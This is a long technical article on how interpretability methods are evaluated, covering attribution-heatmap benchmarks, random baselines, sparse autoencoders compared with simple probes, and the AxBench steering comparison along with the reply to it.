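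Blurring a heatmap had a similar effect. On one network, VGG19, blurring alone raised the score of the pixel-level heatmap from Integrated Gradients above that of Grad-CAM at the last layer.

A low score on this grid doesn't prove that a heatmap is wrong about the model, though. If two cells contain different breeds of dog, the model may use the fur in one cell as evidence for the breed in the other. Rao and colleagues designed a stricter test, DiFull, to rule this out. Each of the four images goes through the network separately and has its own classifier at the end, so the other three cannot affect its result. Any attribution outside the correct cell must therefore be a mistake.

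Rao and colleagues also put the same class in two opposite corners of the grid. Grad-CAM highlighted both corners, although only one could have influenced the output, because it averages gradients over the whole grid and can't distinguish them. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient scored almost perfectly, but they could hardly have failed, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is always zero. Rao and colleagues say that passing DiFull is necessary but not sufficient for a good method, because the test doesn't check where the attribution falls within the correct cell.

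The same method name can cover several procedures. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backwards through the network using rules that the researcher selects. It was the best method overall on the grids, but only with rules that favour positive contributions. It did poorly with rules that gave these contributions little or no extra weight. An author who copies an LRP score from another paper has to check which rules produced it.

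A copied score is therefore comparable only if both papers use the same model, images, replacement value, step size, output, treatment of signs, layer and method settings. An author who can match all of these can probably run the rival method herself.

### Seventeen methods and no single ranking

Even when an author runs every rival method in one setup, the choice of metric can decide the result. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built LATEC, a benchmark with 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six measure whether the heatmap stays stable under small changes, and three measure how simple the heatmap is. They used nine datasets, three each for images, 3D scans and 3D point clouds, and trained or downloaded three kinds of model for each dataset. Excluding cases where a method doesn't work with the model or data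 type, there are 7,560 combinations of method, model, dataset and metric.

One of the 17 methods is occlusion, which covers a patch of the image, records how far the output drops, then moves the patch along. The table shows how occlusion and two other methods ranked on images under seven of the faithfulness metrics. DeepLIFT SHAP is a version of SHAP for neural networks. Rank 1 is the best and 17 the worst, and each rank combines results from several datasets and models.

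| Faithfulness metric | Occlusion | DeepLIFT SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| Region perturbation | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Iterative removal of features | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Insertion | 12 | 2 | 17 |
| Deletion | 15 | 3 | 17 |
| Pixel flipping | 16 | 5 | 17 |

Occlusion beats at least 14 of its 16 rivals on each of the first three metrics in the table, but at most two on each of the last two. Someone introducing occlusion today could test it against all 16 rivals and report correct figures that supported opposite conclusions, depending on whether they included only the first three metrics or only the last two.

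The size of the removed area may account for part of the disagreement. Region perturbation and pixel flipping both remove the most important parts of the image first, but region perturbation removes patches and pixel flipping removes single pixels. Occlusion also works in patches, so it can find an important area but can't rank the pixels inside it. A user who wants to know roughly which parts of the image influenced the model could reasonably trust the patch-based ranks.

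The metrics agree on some methods. DeepLIFT SHAP ranks in the top six on all seven metrics in the table, and LIME never ranks in the top eleven. Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics agreed on each method's rank more closely than random rankings would. They did in a large majority of settings for DeepLIFT SHAP and two other methods, but in only about 27% of settings for occlusion and three others. LIME's low ranks call for caution for a different reason: its results depend heavily on how the researcher divides the image into patches, as Knab and colleagues also found when they compared LIME variants.

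LATEC also showed that an incomplete comparison set can miss a strong method. Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses training examples as reference inputs, was consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and stability. None of the 18 earlier evaluation studies that Klein and colleagues compared had included it.

The backdoor benchmark doesn't include it either. Yang and colleagues tested nine methods, leaving out occlusion, LIME and SHAP as unreliable and slow, and LRP and DeepLIFT because they violate certain mathematical principles. Unlike missing code, these are objections to the methods themselves, but the benchmark could have tested the methods instead of ruling them out by argument. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods, including DeepLIFT, which came third. Only three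 methods appear in both benchmarks: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM.

### Whether a ranking carries over to another model

The two largest comparisons disagree on whether an author can copy the ranking of methods from another paper, even if the scores don't transfer. Klein and colleagues report that rankings usually carry over from one dataset or model to another as long as the type of data stays the same, while Duan and colleagues found that they usually don't.

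Duan and colleagues ran their eight methods on 26 test cases, each consisting of a dataset, a model and a rule for removing pixels. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, and counted a correlation above 0.8 as strong. The correlation was strong in 2 of 18 comparisons where only the model changed, and in 5 of 18 where only the dataset changed. Rankings stayed almost the same between training stages of the same model.

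Both findings could be right. Klein and colleagues combined many metrics, which evens out the quirks of each, while Duan and colleagues looked at one removal rule at a time. With only eight methods, a few close scores swapping ranks can also lower the correlation considerably. The less encouraging result is more relevant to an author thinking of copying a score, because she would normally copy it for a single metric and a single model.

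### Heatmaps that ignore the model

A ranking of 17 methods doesn't show whether any of them is better than a random heatmap unless the ranking includes one. Neither LATEC nor Zhang and colleagues' main table includes a random heatmap. This baseline takes almost no compute and doesn't require anyone else's code, so a missing repository can't explain its absence.

Yang and colleagues found random heatmaps useful for checking the test itself. They had planned to use an invisible trigger on ImageNet as well as on two smaller datasets, but on ImageNet, pixels chosen at random were enough to undo the false decision. They dropped the ImageNet version because it couldn't separate good methods from useless ones.

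*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) made trivial baselines a central part of its benchmark. The benchmark uses generated images of 64 by 64 pixels in which only the shapes of Tetris-like pieces determine the class. In the simplest of its four problems, one class has a T-shaped piece near the top left corner and the other has an L-shaped piece near the bottom right. In the problem that looks hardest, the pieces can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations. Each problem comes with three backgrounds (independent noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs), giving 12 datasets of 40,000 images each.

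They trained two kinds of neural network on every dataset, plus a linear model on the simplest problem, and chose the strength of the shapes so that average accuracy was at least 80%. They then ran sixteen popular attribution methods and four baselines that don't use the model. One baseline assigns random numbers, two are standard edge detectors (the Sobel and Laplace filters), and the last uses the image itself as the heatmap.

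One of their metrics, importance mass accuracy, is the share of the total attribution that falls on the pieces. In the simplest problem, both possible positions count as important because the absence of one piece is as informative as the presence of the other. Each piece has four blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so the two positions cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, or 12.5%. Blurred edges make the area slightly larger, so a random heatmap would score about 0.13. If a paper reported a score of 0.15 without this baseline, readers might think the method had found something.

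Clark and colleagues found that popular methods often did not significantly outperform the random and edge-detection baselines. Edge detectors are harder to beat than random numbers because they will mark some of the pieces' edges. But an edge detector cannot explain a model, because it produces the same heatmap for every model. Matching its score is therefore no evidence that a method responds to the model.

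They also found that explanations of different kinds of model could differ vastly, even though the models had learned the same task. This is another reason not to copy a score when the new experiment uses a different model. The methods Clark and colleagues ran included Gradient SHAP, which Klein and colleagues treat as another name for Expected Gradients, so the method had received some attention before LATEC.

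There is a serious objection to the answer key. Clark and colleagues count a pixel as important only if it has a statistical connection with the class, but a model can make good use of a pixel that has none. Suppose one pixel contains a signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal s exactly. The model depends on the second pixel, x₂, even though x₂ on its own carries no information about the class. Such a pixel is called a suppressor variable. A heatmap that highlights x₂ describes the model correctly, but XAI-TRIS counts it as wrong. The answer key in the opening section's four-feature example had the same problem.

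This objection applies mainly to the smoothed backgrounds and the photographs, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other and can help the model cancel noise. It applies much less to the independent noise, where a background pixel contains no information about the noise on the pieces. Clark and colleagues also ran most methods at their default settings, so some might have done better with tuning. Even so, anyone proposing a new image method can easily add a random heatmap and an edge detector to their results table. Researchers have begun to run similar random controls on sparse autoencoders.

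### Open platforms

A shared platform avoids most of the problems with copying, because every method takes the same test. Duan and colleagues designed their benchmark, Meta-Rank, as an open leaderboard that can take new methods at any time. For each pair of methods it counts how often one ranks above the other across the test cases and converts the result into log-odds:

log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the share of cases that the first method wins. A method that wins 20 of the 26 cases has log-odds of log(20/6), or about 1.2. Each method's final score comes from combining its results against all the others.

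Input × Gradient came first of the eight with a score of 2.32, although it was fifth of six on the credit data in the opening section. Deconvolution, an early method that traces signals backwards through the network, came last with −3.97. The eight scores add up to zero, so a positive score means only that a method did better than the average of those included. Adding a strong ninth method will tend to lower the other scores. An author who cites a Meta-Rank score therefore has to say which methods were on the leaderboard at the time.

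EXACT, a platform introduced in 2024 by the group behind XAI-TRIS, tests explanation methods on data whose important features are known. Researchers upload the code for their own method and can compare it with the other entries without finding or rebuilding anyone else's code. They also can't choose the metric after seeing the results. But the platform can compare only the methods that people submit. Researchers who expect a poor score have little reason to upload their method, and if a method never had public code, someone else would still have to write that code before the platform could test it.

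## Sparse autoencoders as classifiers: an advantage that shrinks when baselines are added

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to name. Researchers had reported that these parts made better classifiers than the raw activity, but most of that advantage disappeared when others added stronger baselines. Unreleased code can excuse leaving out a rival method, but it doesn't excuse leaving these baselines out of some early SAE tests, because they were simple classifiers that any author could have written.

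### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model stores more concepts than the list has numbers. In this account, each concept gets a direction (a pattern across the whole list), and an activation is the sum of the few directions that apply to the current token.

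An SAE tries to undo that sum. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and calculates how strongly each of many features is present:

z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most features can be switched off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both halves to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

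‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The left term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the right term is a penalty on active features. Suppose λ is 0.1. An SAE that describes a token with one feature of strength 4 and an error of 0.5 has a loss of 0.9. If it uses three features with a total strength of 7, the error might fall to 0.3, but the loss would rise to 1.0, so training favours the simpler, one-feature description. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the k strongest.

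No term in this loss measures whether people can understand the features. Researchers name the features after training, usually by having a language model read the passages where each one is most active.

### Features as a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it is toxic, from a model's activations. If SAE features correspond to concepts, a probe that reads a few features should need less training data than one that reads 2,304 numbers that each mix several concepts, and should be harder to mislead.

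*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The questions range from easy, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and the SAEs of Gemma Scope, a large public collection. Two of the paper's five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had helped build Gemma Scope, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result.

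To build an SAE probe, they ran the activation at the last token of each text through the SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" training examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random "yes" example above a random "no" example.

The five baselines used the raw activations:

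- logistic regression
- logistic regression on a compressed version of the activation
- a vote among the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each baseline. To compare methods, they imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method scores best on a validation set (data held back from training) and then evaluates it on the test set. Choosing on validation data matters because someone who tries dozens of SAE probes and reports the best test score will beat a single baseline partly by luck. They ran this procedure with the baselines alone and again with SAE probes added. The change in test score measures how much adding SAE probes helps the practitioner.

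With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. SAEs were supposed to help most under difficult conditions, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested them under four such conditions.

| Difficulty | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
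| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples in the "yes" class | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe worse on average than logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with translated or otherwise altered test texts | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

The last two rows compare one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because a practitioner can't use a corrupted or unrepresentative validation set to choose between methods.

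An SAE probe can fail when the text is translated. One feature that detects the phrase "living room" scores 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, and it doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", doesn't indicate this limit.

SAE features also helped to find faults in two datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues later found that ordinary logistic regression could reveal the same faults. One feature, which responds to ungrammatical sentences, often conflicted with the labels of CoLA, a well-known test of grammar, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Another feature exposed a shortcut in a set of human and AI texts, where the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop.

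The SAE kept some advantage on CoLA, where its single grammar feature was more accurate on sentences with wrong labels than either logistic regression or a probe with 128 features. But a classifier with only one feature has little capacity to learn the mistakes in its training labels, so an equally restricted baseline, which Kantamneni and colleagues did not report, might have done as well.

### From nine wins to four

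Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines. They used a single dataset, and their probes read the whole text instead of only the last token. They took each feature's highest activation across all tokens (max-pooling). This suits an SAE because a high value means the feature's concept came up somewhere in the text.

They max-pooled the baseline's activations in the same way, but treating two methods identically can put one at a disadvantage. A single number in a raw activation has no clear meaning, so its highest value across a text is not very informative. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that baselines of this kind do poorly.

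A better baseline can learn which tokens to read. Kantamneni and colleagues built one that scores a text as

Σ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and q and v are learned vectors. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe detects there. This attention-pooled probe has only two learned parameters per activation dimension and doesn't use an SAE.

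The results below show how often an SAE probe came out ahead.

| SAE probes | Baselines | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the bottom row, each side used its validation scores to choose between the two options. Adding this one baseline removed more than half of the SAE probes' wins in the middle row. Without it, a paper could have reported that pooling made SAE probes almost nine times as likely to win.

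The counts behind the percentages are small. Kantamneni and colleagues write that they used 60 datasets for this experiment, but their table of scores lists 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The fall from 19.6% to 8.7% therefore amounts to five datasets. Even in the middle row, SAE probes failed to win on 37 of the 46, so their advantage was limited to a minority of datasets before the extra baseline reduced it.

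On some datasets the reversal is large. When the task was to recognise places in Manhattan, logistic regression on the last token scored 0.780 and the best SAE probe scored 0.805, but the attention-pooled probe reached 0.872. On tweets that express happiness, the best SAE probe still led by 0.853 to 0.851, but that difference is too small to mean much.

### Why other studies favoured SAEs

A weak baseline probably explains part of the disagreement between studies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 SAE studies, discusses a positive result by Gallifant and colleagues, who also used Gemma models. Gallifant and colleagues pooled SAE features over the whole text but compared them with baselines that read only the last token. The middle row of the table has the same mismatch.

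However, Lamsiyah et al. warn against attributing every difference to the baseline. Gallifant et al. and Kantamneni et al. both tested pooling, so pooling alone can't explain why they disagree. Their studies also differ in other ways. Gallifant et al. used all of an SAE's features instead of a selected few, converted each feature to 0 or 1, and used safety-related datasets. Kantamneni et al. found that converting features to 0 or 1 made pooled probes worse, but they used 128 selected features. Finding the cause of the disagreement would require adding an attention-pooled baseline to the original experiment and changing nothing else.

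Kantamneni and colleagues also list three positive results outside probing. SAEs helped to remove bias from classifiers, to find unwanted features in a model that predicts human preferences, and to stop a model from writing a particular kind of code. Each study looked closely at a single example, and the quality of the baselines varied.

### SAEs with random parts

Comparing an SAE with other probes shows whether it is useful for classification, but not whether it has found the concepts the model uses. There is no list of those concepts to check against. Researchers studying image attribution faced a similar problem and used random heatmaps and edge detectors as controls.

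Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built the equivalent controls for SAEs. They trained SAEs with part of the network held at or near random values:

- **Frozen Decoder.** Every feature keeps a random direction. The encoder still learns when each feature should be active.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The directions start at random and may move only a little. Their cosine similarity to the starting direction (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) has to stay at 0.8 or above.
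- **Frozen Encoder.** The encoder's weights are random, so chance largely determines which texts activate a feature. The SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.

According to the paper's summary, these controls match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

For the interpretability score, one language model describes a feature from passages that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages will activate it. Half of them do, so random guessing would score 0.5. The probing test picks the single feature that best separates two classes and measures its accuracy, and random guessing would again score 0.5. The editing test tries to change one fact in the model and leave others alone. For example, it swaps features between "Paris"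 and "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how well the intended change succeeds and how well the other facts are preserved.

The three headline pairs don't all use the same control. The table gives scores for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

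| Version | Reconstruction | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the Frozen Decoder, which does badly at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which does worse at probing. Reporting the best control for each metric is reasonable for testing the metric, since one random version with a high score is enough to show the score doesn't prove learning. But a reader of the summary could easily imagine a single random SAE that is nearly as good as a trained one on every metric, and the experiment didn't produce one.

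### What near-equality shows

Whether a control counts as random depends on what the metric measures. The interpretability score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the control that nearly matches the trained SAE, but its encoder learned freely, so its score doesn't show that random patterns of activity look meaningful. The Frozen Encoder is the right control for that question, and with the BatchTopK design, only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. That is still enough that a handful of well-described features doesn't prove an SAE works.

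The Soft-Frozen Decoder can also learn a good deal within its limit, so its directions are less random than they sound. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of one of them being able to align exactly with a given concept is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. But a direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point and still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a chosen concept, because the starting point is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the concept and 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

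Their own results suggest that much of the editing performance comes from the small movements that the control allows. With random directions that can't move, the editing score is 0.562 when every direction is equally likely at the start. The score rises to 0.681 if the directions can move as far as a similarity of 0.95, and to 0.728 if they can move as far as 0.80.

The probing result casts more doubt on the metric. The SAEs in this experiment have 73,728 features, and the test picks the best one for each concept, so some features will do well by chance. Even the Frozen Encoder covers 62% of the gap between guessing and the trained SAE's score. A probing score of 0.70 therefore means little unless it is compared with the random control's score.

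Another weakness of the editing test is that an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. It would fail completely at the intended change but preserve everything else, and the score averages the two. At layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAEs score 0.51 and the controls between 0.49 and 0.51. At the one layer of Llama-3-8B in the study, the trained SAEs score 0.53 and the controls between 0.48 and 0.52. In these cases, the trained and random versions score nearly the same because neither does much better than no edit.

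"Match" is also too strong a word for the results as a whole. Korznikov and colleagues trained each version three times and ran 30 comparisons per metric across models, layers and two types of SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for reconstruction, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. With only three runs of each version, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

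Another of their experiments tests the SAEs more directly. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and checked how many features each SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all common ones. Reconstructing the data well is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

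Korznikov and colleagues argue that real models would be even harder, because real features are correlated. That isn't certain, because the artificial activations were more crowded, which should make them harder to untangle. They had only 100 numbers each, or five for every active feature, compared with about 14 for the SAEs in the table.

### How large a difference has to be

The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 could be real or noise in the test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, which Chanin helped write. He ran each test five times on the same public SAE with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two scores from single runs must be for the difference to be reliable.

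| Test | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Probing, one feature, original version with 5 datasets | 0.035 |
| Probing, one feature, newer version with 113 datasets | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.004 |

Chanin used the same model and layer as the main random-control experiment, so the thresholds should apply at least roughly. The probing gap of 0.029 is small enough to be noise between two single scores, but the interpretability gap of about 0.03 is not. The editing gap of 0.008 also exceeds its threshold, but the thresholds only account for variation between repeated tests of one SAE. When Korznikov and colleagues retrained the SAE with a different seed, the editing score typically moved by about 0.05, so the random version's lead of 0.008 is not evidence that it edits better.

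The newer probing test uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected to compare SAEs with ordinary probes. Chanin found it the most reliable test for comparing SAEs with one another, so it would be a better choice for repeating the random controls.

Two other tests did so badly that Chanin recommends dropping them. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the features most closely tied to one concept and checks whether probes for related concepts still work. Spurious Correlation Removal checks whether removing features can stop a probe from relying on a misleading association. Under some settings, an SAE's scores on both tests fell the longer it trained.

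The remaining tests can distinguish very different SAEs, but often not SAEs that differ only by the small changes papers usually propose. Chanin trained four close variants of one design, each from three random seeds, and examined 34 measures. Only seven could reliably separate the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the unreliable measures, the best variant was different for each seed. An author who trained each variant once and used one of these measures could have reported an improvement that depended on the seed.

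Even a reliable interpretability score would not show whether an SAE is useful. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied 90 SAEs and found only a weak rank correlation, about 0.30, between an SAE's interpretability and how well it worked for steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its output.

### Known and unknown concepts

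Defenders of SAEs can reply that probing is the wrong test. A probe needs labelled examples of a known concept, whereas an SAE learns its features without labels and might reveal a concept that nobody was looking for. Peng and colleagues make this case in their 2025 paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe for a known target, and they find an SAE more compelling when a researcher wants a set of features to reuse across many questions.

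This defence is fair, and Kantamneni and colleagues accept part of it. Logistic regression gives one direction for each question, while an SAE can split the answer into several features, many of which already have public descriptions. In the grammar and AI-text examples, they noticed the problem through an SAE feature before showing that logistic regression could have found it. That order is slight evidence that SAEs are useful for exploration.

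The defence still needs baselines. A researcher could explore a model without an SAE by reading the texts that most strongly activate its individual neurons. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work that found some of a model's built-in units nearly as interpretable as SAE features. A fair test of discovery would give one group of researchers SAE features and another group these units, allow both the same amount of time, and count the faults or concepts that each group found and could confirm.

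### Open and closed models

Outsiders could run all these tests because the models were open. Anyone with an open model can record its activations and train both an SAE and the baselines on them. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have to train SAEs because they could use those in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar collection for a Llama model. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own, which took about 12 hours each on a single graphics processor.

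Companies have also built SAEs for closed models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Outsiders couldn't test such an SAE even if it were published, because it takes the model's activations as input and only the company can record them. Without those activations, outsiders also can't train an attention-pooled probe or build a random control. Tools that trace how features affect one another need at least as much access, because they follow the computation through the model.

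Rebuilding a closed method on an open model is useful, but it doesn't establish whether the method worked on the original model. If the rebuilt SAE does worse than a simple probe on Gemma, the method may still have worked on Claude, because the model, the training data and the size of the SAE are all different. For the same reason, a success on Gemma wouldn't confirm a company's claim about its own model.

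Kantamneni and colleagues could not check Anthropic's positive result because they had no access to its synthetic dataset about biological weapons. The SAE probes might have won because this is one of the rare datasets that favor them, or because the max-pooled baseline was weak. There are good reasons not to publish such data, but Anthropic could train an attention-pooled probe on it and report the score without releasing the data or the model.

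## Steering language models: the AxBench result and the reply

Stronger baselines removed most of the advantage that researchers had claimed for SAE features as classifiers. In AxBench, a team at Stanford ran a similar comparison for steering (changing a model's activations to change its output), and SAEs did far worse than prompting and fine-tuning. Defenders of SAEs replied that the comparison was unfair to SAEs because many features had poor labels and nobody had checked which ones could steer the model. They got much higher scores by choosing better features, but they mostly compared those scores with old results for the other methods.

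### How to steer with a feature

To make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher first looks for an SAE feature whose description mentions the bridge. The feature has a direction v at one layer of the model. While the model runs, she replaces the activation h at each token with

h + α m v

where v has length 1, m is the feature's highest known activation, and α is a steering factor that she chooses. If m is 50 and α is 2, she adds 100 times the direction. The later layers work from the changed activation, the model picks its next token, and she repeats the addition until the text is finished. A variant called clamping sets the feature's own activation to a chosen value instead of adding to it.

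The steering strength has to suit the feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of a feature for hair, which has no effect at a low steering factor. At a medium factor, the model describes a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess, and at a high factor it writes "hair" over and over.

The simplest alternative is prompting, where the researcher puts an instruction to mention the concept before the user's request. Another is fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights on examples of the wanted text. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

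W′ = W + ABᵀ

If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it holds 4 million numbers, while A and B, with four columns each, hold 16,000 in total.

Difference in means (DiffMean) doesn't need any training. The researcher collects activations from texts with the concept and texts without it, averages each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(with the concept) − mean(without it)

She then adds v to the activations exactly as she would add an SAE direction, so the two methods differ only in where the direction comes from.

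### What AxBench tested

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared these methods in *AxBench*, using the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts descriptions of SAE features written by language models. The plain SAE method used the feature whose description supplied the concept. The supervised methods got 144 example texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote that half, and the model under test wrote the rest.

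In the detection task, each method had to tell whether a text contained the concept. Some test texts were made deliberately hard by using a related word in another sense. The score is the AUC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering task, the model answered ten ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering factors, chose the best one for each concept on five of the instructions, and scored the method on the other five. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

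3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, but any zero rating makes the whole score zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instruction written by GPT-4o-mini; for detection, GPT-4o-mini rates the text | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains small edits to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights (2B model and 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 |
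| LoRA | Trains a small added set of weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Subtracts average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the feature that supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Uses the feature that best detects the concept in the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | Finds the main direction among differences between random pairs of activations | 0.712 | 0.127 |
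| PCA | Finds the direction along which activations vary most | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Uses a trained classifier's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Trains a vector to make the example texts likelier | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Bag of words | Counts words and ignores the model | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | Attribution from a trained classifier | 0.426 | – |
| Input × Gradient | Attribution from a trained classifier | 0.246 | – |

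Prompting beat the SAE on 94.5% of concepts, counting a tie as half a win. DiffMean beat it on only 58.7% overall, and on 52.2% at the later layer of the larger model. The SAE steered better than four of the other methods (LAT, PCA, the linear probe and the supervised steering vector). Comparing it with only those four would have made it look like the best method.

SAE-A was meant to make the comparison fairer to SAEs, since most of the other methods had learned from the labelled examples. Using the same examples to pick the feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as counting words. Steering didn't improve. A feature that responds strongly to a concept may do little to make the model write about it.

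Wu and colleagues had a stake in the result, because ReFT-r1 is their own method. But they also tried clamping, which Anthropic's researchers had used, and found that it roughly halved the SAE's steering score, to 0.088. They conceded that poor automatic descriptions, which tend to cover single words and miss broader ideas, explain at least part of the SAE's low score.

### Why these baselines had been missing

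Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a common benchmark, since earlier tests of steering covered few methods and a narrow set of tasks. Unreleased code played no part, because DiffMean takes only a few lines to program and researchers were already using it to edit generated images in 2016.

Two further reasons seem likely. First, the best-known early result, a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, was a demonstration, and showing that a feature can steer a model doesn't require a rival method. Second, DiffMean and fine-tuning need examples for every concept, so SAEs looked like the practical choice for anyone who wanted thousands of concepts. The second reason mostly no longer applies, because a language model can now write the examples. In AxBench, the 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent.

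### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues replied in May 2025 that AxBench had used the wrong features. They distinguished features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model produce that concept, and found that few features do both. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school".

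They measure a feature's effect with an output score, which needs no labelled examples. First they find the 20 tokens that the feature's direction favours most. Then they amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral opening ("In my experience,") and look at whichever of those tokens now ranks highest as the next word. The output score is the increase in

(1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

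They tested the idea on AxBench's concepts for the 9B model, keeping only the features whose output score reached a threshold.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output score of 0.1 or more | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, copied from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, copied from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
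| Prompting, copied from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

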